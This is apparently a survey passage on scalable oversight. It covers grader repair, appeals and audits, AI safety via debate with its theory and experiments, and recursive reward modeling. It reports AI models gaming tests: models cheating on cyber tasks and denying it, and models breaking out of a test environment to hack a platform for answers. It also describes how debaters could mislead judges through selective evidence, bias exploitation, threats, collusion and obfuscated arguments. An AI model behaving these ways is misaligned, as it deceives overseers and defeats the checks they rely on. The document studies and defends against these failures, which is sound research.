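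*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get a test's answers, according to *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

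The argument about objectives therefore explains where the behavior comes from better than it shows how to remove it. Telling a model the rules helps, but it does not undo what the model learned from earlier rewards. Developers need sound graders throughout training and still need to test the resulting model for habits it picked up from unsound ones.

### Courts for graders

Developers who patch graders by hand may fall behind as agents improve, so some now use AI to repair graders. Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to reject the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. Without the solver, the fixer could succeed by rejecting everything. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests the repaired graders against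 stronger agents that took no part in the repairs.

Such loops still need someone to decide whether a borderline solution is a hack. An agent can generate any number of attempts, but judgments about what people intended remain scarce. This is a reason to surround the grader with institutions like those of a legal system, which also has to reach verdicts when every participant may be mistaken or dishonest.

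One such institution is a right of appeal, which would let an agent with an impossible task report the problem instead of cheating to earn reward. The agent would give evidence that is easy to check, such as a missing file. To discourage frivolous appeals, developers would have the agent state the probability *p* that its appeal will succeed and give it a score of −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if not. For an appeal with a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 gives an average score of −0.21, while stating 1 gives −0.7. Under this rule alone, the agent would do best by never appealing, which scores 0. Developers would therefore have to penalize missed appeals too, for instance by planting impossible tasks and checking whether the agent appeals, though an agent might learn to recognize the planted tasks.

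Another approach is confession, in which the agent would describe any shortcuts it took after finishing a task and earn a reward for the accuracy of its account. That reward has to stay separate from the reward for the work, or the agent could gain reward by cheating just to have something to confess.

Random audits would cover runs in which the grader finds no cheating and the agent confesses to none. If audits are rare, the penalties must be severe. For example, if cheating gains an agent 0.8 on average and auditors examine 5% of runs, the penalty for getting caught must exceed 16 to outweigh the gain, even if the auditors recognize every hack.

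These additions give the agent new ways to influence its evaluation. A persuasive appeal could sway a reviewer, so the reviewer might record a first opinion before reading it. An audit helps only if the auditor has information that the grader lacked. An auditor who checked only the file of customer groupings would also pass the copied answer.

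## Debate: evidence that neither debater can forge

A grader can only run the tests that someone thought to write. Another way to check an answer is to reward a second AI system for finding faults in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game in which two agents, which can be copies of one model, argue before a human judge. The judge's verdict is used to train both agents.

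### How the game works

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.

After training, developers can stop at the second step and use the answer without holding a debate.

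Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer halfway through, for instance to Hawaii, loses. They never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each agent raises only its strongest objection. A short debate can therefore settle a question with far too many considerations to list.

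The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, an agent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues regard that claim as something to test in each setting.

### An opponent and a coin

The judge sees little beyond what the debaters choose to show, so the agents being evaluated supply most of the information used to evaluate them. Separating the judge from the debaters therefore depends on each debater gaining by exposing the other's falsehoods, and on some evidence that neither can fake.

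The opponent is useful only while the debaters' interests conflict. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but the agents could then agree on a consistent set of lies. A capable agent might also tamper with the game, for example by hacking the software so that both agents win forever. The other agent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to if the hack succeeded.

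Besides an opposing debater, debate needs a way for the judge to settle disagreements. Irving and colleagues write that debate works only if the context the agents reveal "cannot be a lie." In their example, Alice says a coin landed heads and Bob says it landed tails. If nobody shows the judge the coin, more argument cannot help the judge decide.

A very small amount of reliable evidence can support a long debate. In another version of the game, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If either debater misdescribes a pixel, the other can reveal it and win, so a debater who doesn't challenge a description concedes it. Irving and colleagues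 found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, but did not run a formal experiment.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this condition mathematically. The world is a list of features, the debaters take turns revealing them, and the judge can check one of them. A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. But the debaters can still choose which true facts to reveal. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* turns each are enough, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone.

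With fewer turns, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether an even number of 11 fair coins landed heads. After seeing ten of them, the judge still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly. An honest debater with only ten turns needs the opponent to reveal the last coin, but the opponent can reveal irrelevant facts instead.

### Finding one false number

A debate about prime numbers shows how a judge can check a count that they could not do themselves. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice divides it again.

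| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

After four challenges, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each challenge halves the range, so a range of about a million numbers would take 20 challenges. The number 15 has the same role as the pixel, since neither debater can change whether it is prime. If Alice had given the correct total, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

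### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues generalize this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. They then ask which yes-or-no questions a debate before *H* can settle.

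Working alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for *H* to check, as with a completed sudoku, the class is NP. If Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob gives a reply *y*, Alice wins when she has an *x* that survives every possible *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Longer debates add more alternations of ∃ and ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. The proof uses the known fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula. The formula describes a two-player game, so perfect play gives the right answer.

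The theorem assumes a judge who never errs and agents with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. Experiments with human and model judges have since tested how well real judges do. Training may also fail to produce perfect play. For example, two agents that have become honest may forget how to refute lies, and lying would then help an agent win again.

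Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose Alice reports the result of a simulation in which every step includes some random variation. She can choose the variations so that the result is extremely unlikely but each step looks plausible, which leaves Bob with no false step to point out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. In its protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation with a million steps, naming one takes 20 bits and checking it takes three more. For a trillion steps, the total is 43 bits. More generally, a judge can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the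 problem's size. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to find the wrong step.

Alice must also commit to every value before Bob names a step, or she could adjust the values around it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a similar safeguard for debates in ordinary language. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient.

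### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal and could not falsify them.

The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels and kept fixed during the debates. Before each move, the debaters' search algorithm tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate how they would end. The table shows how often the correct digit won.

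| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, the liar had to name a digit before either debater revealed a pixel. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The liar still did much worse than without commitment, when it could change its lie during the game and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Commitment let the honest debater choose pixels that ruled out the one digit the liar had named.

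Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Every pixel the debaters revealed was genuine, but the rules let them reveal only pixels that were part of the writing, not the black background. The honest debater therefore could not prove that a 5 was not an 8, because that required showing black where the 8 would have a stroke.

Training the judge alongside the debaters would have spoiled the test, because the researchers would have had to tell the judge the correct digit after each game to train it. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has that information, and any improvement might have come from the labels rather than the arguments. The judge and the honest debater could also have developed a code in which, for example, a pixel near the top meant a 7.

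The researchers also decided in advance which debater would be honest. The experiment shows that the honest debater usually beats the dishonest one before this judge, but it doesn't show that agents would learn to be honest through training.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The debate about primes works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. For large numbers that may be impossible in practice, since the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n*-bit numbers. If Alice gives a wrong total for 200-bit numbers, Bob may be sure it is wrong but unable to tell which half contains the error.

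Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous statements. But a dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody knew how to factor. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, and cites a test that shows this without finding the factors, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks a number *X*, and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these two claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof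 must be wrong, but that it is hard to say which. If the judge checks a few steps at random, both arguments will almost certainly look sound.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could cope with this example, because the honest debater might explain why a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They could not find a similar solution for their physics questions. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, the error is in one of those two claims, and the debater doesn't know which. In the simplest case, repeating this for ten rounds hides a single error among 1,024 statements.

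Honest arguments can be long too, so distrusting every long argument would not help. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. For the most disputed of the final claims, one side gave a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave 96%, a difference few judges could assess.

Obfuscation leaves the evidence intact, since the judge can still check any single claim, but the opponent no longer knows which claim to have checked. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out and checked in full, which is far less than PSPACE. An expert's well-founded confidence may rest on experience that no fully written-out argument captures. Barnes and Christiano think the problem may also limit amplification, a related scheme in which a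 person breaks a hard question into easier ones and a model answers those.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and Bob's new estimates determine whether his earlier one was consistent with them. Alice wins the size of the discrepancy if she bet in the right direction and loses it otherwise. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

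Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that an estimate is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She also misses the initial reward for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original claim, because Bob has said that the claim is false.

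Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true and he says one is false, each of his estimates is off by only 0.1, so Alice wins little by exposing him. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are. To make up for Alice's earlier losses, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

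Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument can secure a minimum average payoff, and that Bob can keep a frequently dishonest Alice below it. For the honest case, they assume that Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim. They also assume that the final human judgments are correct. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to the strategy Alice has settled on.

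The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. It constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates toward the truth, which nobody running the debate would know. Three new coauthors found and fixed an error in the published theorem's definition of stability, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this makes debate less useful, though in their view not less safe. Requiring stable arguments may exclude many mathematical proofs, since a single wrong step can ruin the result. They suggest that debaters could write those parts of their arguments in Lean for a computer to check.

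### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too much on small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with it. A person checks the last subclaim.

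Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers, 66 of them, support some statistical method. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those, even though he doesn't know which they are. If she had said that 50 papers support the method, being wrong about a single one could have changed the result. Bob would then have had to check all 50, so the protocol rejects her argument.

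If each paper's support in turn depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. When Bob has a one in four chance of following a falsehood at each of the three levels, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie. Running it 300 times raises the chance to about 99%. Alice must commit to her answers before Bob picks a subclaim to check, since she could otherwise correct that subclaim first.

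The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Following the protocol honestly is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The new protocol is a clear improvement in most of these respects, but it does not reduce the number of questions needed to check delicate arguments. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. The number of questions grows as ρ raised to the number of levels, so ten necessary subclaims at each of six levels would take on the order of a million questions.

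Sometimes an opponent may not be necessary. Li and colleagues describe 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. One version requires a computation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments it uses are wrong, which is also a form of stability.

### Learning from a judge's mistakes

These protocols describe how debaters should play but include little about how they learn to do so. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's rule in advance and have to work it out from successive verdicts, without ever learning the true answers.

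In this setting, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can lead the learner to give many wrong answers. For any number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which the best learner gives at most *d* wrong answers if the judge never errs. In the same cases, if the judge errs *k* times, every learner gives a number of wrong answers at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, by contrast, a good method's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels. These results describe worst cases, not how often real debates would behave this way.

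Competition can also hinder learning. In some of the cases Lechner and colleagues built, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. But cooperating debaters gain nothing by exposing each other, so the method relies on them to raise objections in good faith. A developer who used them to speed up learning would give up the incentive supposed to keep debaters honest.

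## Debate: arguments that sway the judge

A debater who cannot fake the evidence can still influence how the judge interprets it. Suppose two debaters quote a contract accurately. One of them could still lead the judge to a wrong verdict by quoting only the favorable clauses, hiding a weak point in legal jargon, or threatening the judge.

### Winning with genuine evidence

In the mathematical model by Kovařík and Carey, selection can leave a judge undecided, as with the 11 coins, but it can also mislead them. Suppose the question is whether a bridge passed all five of its inspections, and the judge starts by giving each a 50% chance of being a pass. It did pass all five, but each debater has only three turns. The honest debater reveals three passes, and the dishonest one reveals irrelevant facts. The judge now gives the bridge a 25% chance of having passed all five, so the false answer wins.

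In another example, a dishonest debater stalls by revealing a real but unusual problem that has an equally unusual fix. The judge's belief in the right answer drops to zero until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix. If there are enough such problems, or if each fix takes several turns to explain, the honest debater runs out of time.

The judge in these examples interprets each fact correctly but treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. Real judges may also start with a false belief that a debater can appeal to, or trust whoever speaks longer or sounds more expert.

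A debater can use threats or bribes to change the judge's verdict without changing which answer the judge believes is right. Kovařík and Carey note that the debater need not be able to carry out a threat, as long as the judge believes it can. Better evidence about the question would not help, because the judge may already know the right answer.

Debaters may collude by each ignoring the other's mistakes in return for the same treatment. Rewarding both debaters when both answers look good can encourage this, and so can penalizing both when the debate is inconclusive.

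Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. If the order strongly affects who wins, the outcome probably doesn't track the truth. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the outcome does track the truth, since a debater who exploits the judge's false beliefs could win whether speaking first or second. They also suggest a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but that question may be even harder to judge than the original.

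### What judges could see in the early experiments

Most of the best-known experiments from 2022 to 2024 used multiple-choice questions about long stories. One side argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The experiments differed in how much of the story the judge could see.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the full text of a story. Some judges also saw short excerpts that supported each answer, and others saw the excerpts together with written arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

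One possible reason was that neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant.

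The first clear success came a year later. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could not read the story, but debaters could quote from it, and the software showed the judge which quotations were accurate. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then either give a verdict or continue for a small deduction from their score.

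Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy (78% and 80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Could the judge ask questions? | Result |
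|---|---|---|---|
| One round of arguments, 2022 | All of it, for 90 seconds | No | No gain from arguments |
| Two rounds of arguments, 2022 | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | No | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without |
| Human debates, 2023 | Quotations only | Yes | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy |
| Debates between trained models, 2024 | Quotations only | No | 77% in debate, 68% in consultancy |

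The 2022 and 2023 experiments differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. But judges in 2022 could look for the answer themselves, and the comparison group had the same excerpts, so the arguments had less to add. In 2023, the judge depended on the debaters for all the evidence.

The last row comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). They had copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, debate each other, and reinforced speeches that made the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the speaker's answer. As the debater trained, the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

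Training also led the debaters to quote about twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with another model as judge, but this was much less true of consultants, which had probably learned what persuades one particular judge.

Refutation contributed little to these results. When the judge saw speeches for both answers from speakers who had not read each other's arguments, accuracy was 75%, only two points lower than in a full debate. Most of the advantage over consultancy therefore came from seeing a case for each answer. This matches the 2022 finding that excerpts helped and arguments did not, but offers little support for the idea that debate works because opponents expose lies.

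### Detective stories with manipulated speeches

None of these experiments isolated the effect of style, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judge had not read.

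The researchers wrote one ordinary debate per story, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. For each side, they targeted four weaknesses and wrote two versions for each, which gave 17 debates per story, including the ordinary one, and 68 in all. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

The manipulations moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by an estimated 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker's speeches were manipulated and 50% of the time when the second speaker's were. The shift is about half that 17-point gap.

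| Manipulation | Weakness it targets | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Giving early information too much weight | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Overlooking bad reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Mistaking technical language for expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Mistaking length for quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, because only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The estimates are too similar and too uncertain to rank.

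The manipulations were also stronger than typical ones. Before the study, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from selected manipulations, but it is still relevant to trained debaters because training also selects for whatever sways a judge.

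Speaking order also seemed to matter. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not that speaker was right. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the preference may come from the stories. Kovařík and Carey propose reversing the order within each story, which would separate the two explanations.

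### What trained opponents might do

Debate's defenders claim that honesty wins at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy. The detective stories do not test this claim, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulated side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. The opponent therefore never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon. An honest debater trained against such tricks might learn to expose them.

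An honest debater could use the same tricks. If jargon helps both sides equally, its effects on the verdict may cancel, much as those of neutral corruption do, although both debaters would waste words on it. A bias that helps false answers more than true ones would be worse. Liu and colleagues estimate one shift for both sides, so their analysis does not show whether false answers gain more.

The encouraging results may also depend on the debaters' skill. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have defeated the honest ones. But in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters on both sides could therefore raise or lower the judge's accuracy.

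Training brings debaters closer to equilibrium. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The model being trained solved a problem as Alice, then criticized the solution as Bob. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

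Without Bob, Alice learned to persuade the judge that wrong answers were right, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

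This success depended on word limits. In early runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. If Bob always wins, Alice gets the same reward for right and wrong answers and has nothing to learn from. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also kept Bob from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

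A word limit stops debaters from swaying the judge with longer arguments, but the developer has to know that length can sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and others, in which debate training improved answers to easier mathematics problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that the set-ups differed, because the model in the Wells study could already solve most of its problems before training.

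### Judges who check and judges who repeat

A critic helps only if the judge can use the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer. In consultancy, the model that proposed the answer defended it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither model had to argue for something it considered false, so the comparison is fairer than earlier ones, which forced the consultant to lie half the time.

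The next table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
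| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. Because both conditions failed together, five pairs are too few to show which one matters more.

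Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. One message from the critic was enough, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. Rebuttals may still matter during training. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, Alice exploited it sooner, but letting her answer Bob's critique compensated for this.

Debate may help human judges even where it does not help weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known technical subjects. About half started with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since the debate group started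 lower, the final gap of about 9 points is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the 16-point gain.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate strengthened some judges' existing beliefs. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief about the subject, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned false beliefs more often, and its accuracy when given one rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

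### Making judges harder to sway

One proposed remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury, which helps only if its members tend to make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. But if a debater exploits a bias they all share and lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

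Carro and colleagues found some support for juries of people. When they combined individual verdicts into majority votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. They calculated these votes from verdicts people had already given elsewhere in the study. When groups discussed a debate together, accuracy stayed at about 62%.

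When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel, voting brought no significant gain, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that could disagree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7%). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more judges of the same kind made no significant difference.

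Judges could also follow explicit criteria, for instance by rating the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. Liu and colleagues propose this because checklists have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, however, since a checklist could lead every judge to make the same mistake. The value of checklists for AI debates is still untested.

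Training can correct some of a judge's weaknesses. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on past human verdicts, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. For human judges, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round when a judge wants to decide after the first round or immediately after changing their mind. A third of wrong verdicts in their debates came from judges who stopped at those points, which gave the honest debater no chance to respond.

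Judges can also abstain. In the two-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Among judges who had read both rounds, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, while abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%. But confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the human debates of 2023, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

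The remedy closest to the original idea of debate is to have judges compare each argument with the evidence. In the detective study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This does not show that telling people to look at physical evidence would help, because more careful readers may do so anyway. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side also chose it less often (48% versus 63%), but they answered that question after their verdict and may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

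When the judge is a model, Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This test needs questions with known answers, and a judge that checks a short program may not be able to check a research plan.

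## Recursive reward modeling: evaluators built from earlier agents

A person who cannot check a research plan alone might be able to check it with help from AI systems that each check a part. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed building evaluators this way, with each generation of agents helping people train the next. They call this recursive reward modeling. It extends reward modeling, a simpler method that needs no assistants.

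### A model that stands in for the person

In reward modeling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behavior, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts at a task. A reward model learns to predict these judgments and then scores the agent in the person's place. The agent learns from these scores through reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm works out which actions led to a good result, so the person does not have to do this or rate every action.

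The method assumes that a model can learn what people want accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in debates are a reason to doubt that this always works.

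### Help from the previous agent

The recursion begins with an agent A₁ that a person can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps the person evaluate A₂ on a harder task, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps evaluate Aₖ. The helping agent might summarize a lot of material, look up relevant facts, or solve a small problem the person assigns it.

Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft in full. Assistant agents could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each job is narrower than writing the book, so the person can train the assistants first by judging their summaries and comments.

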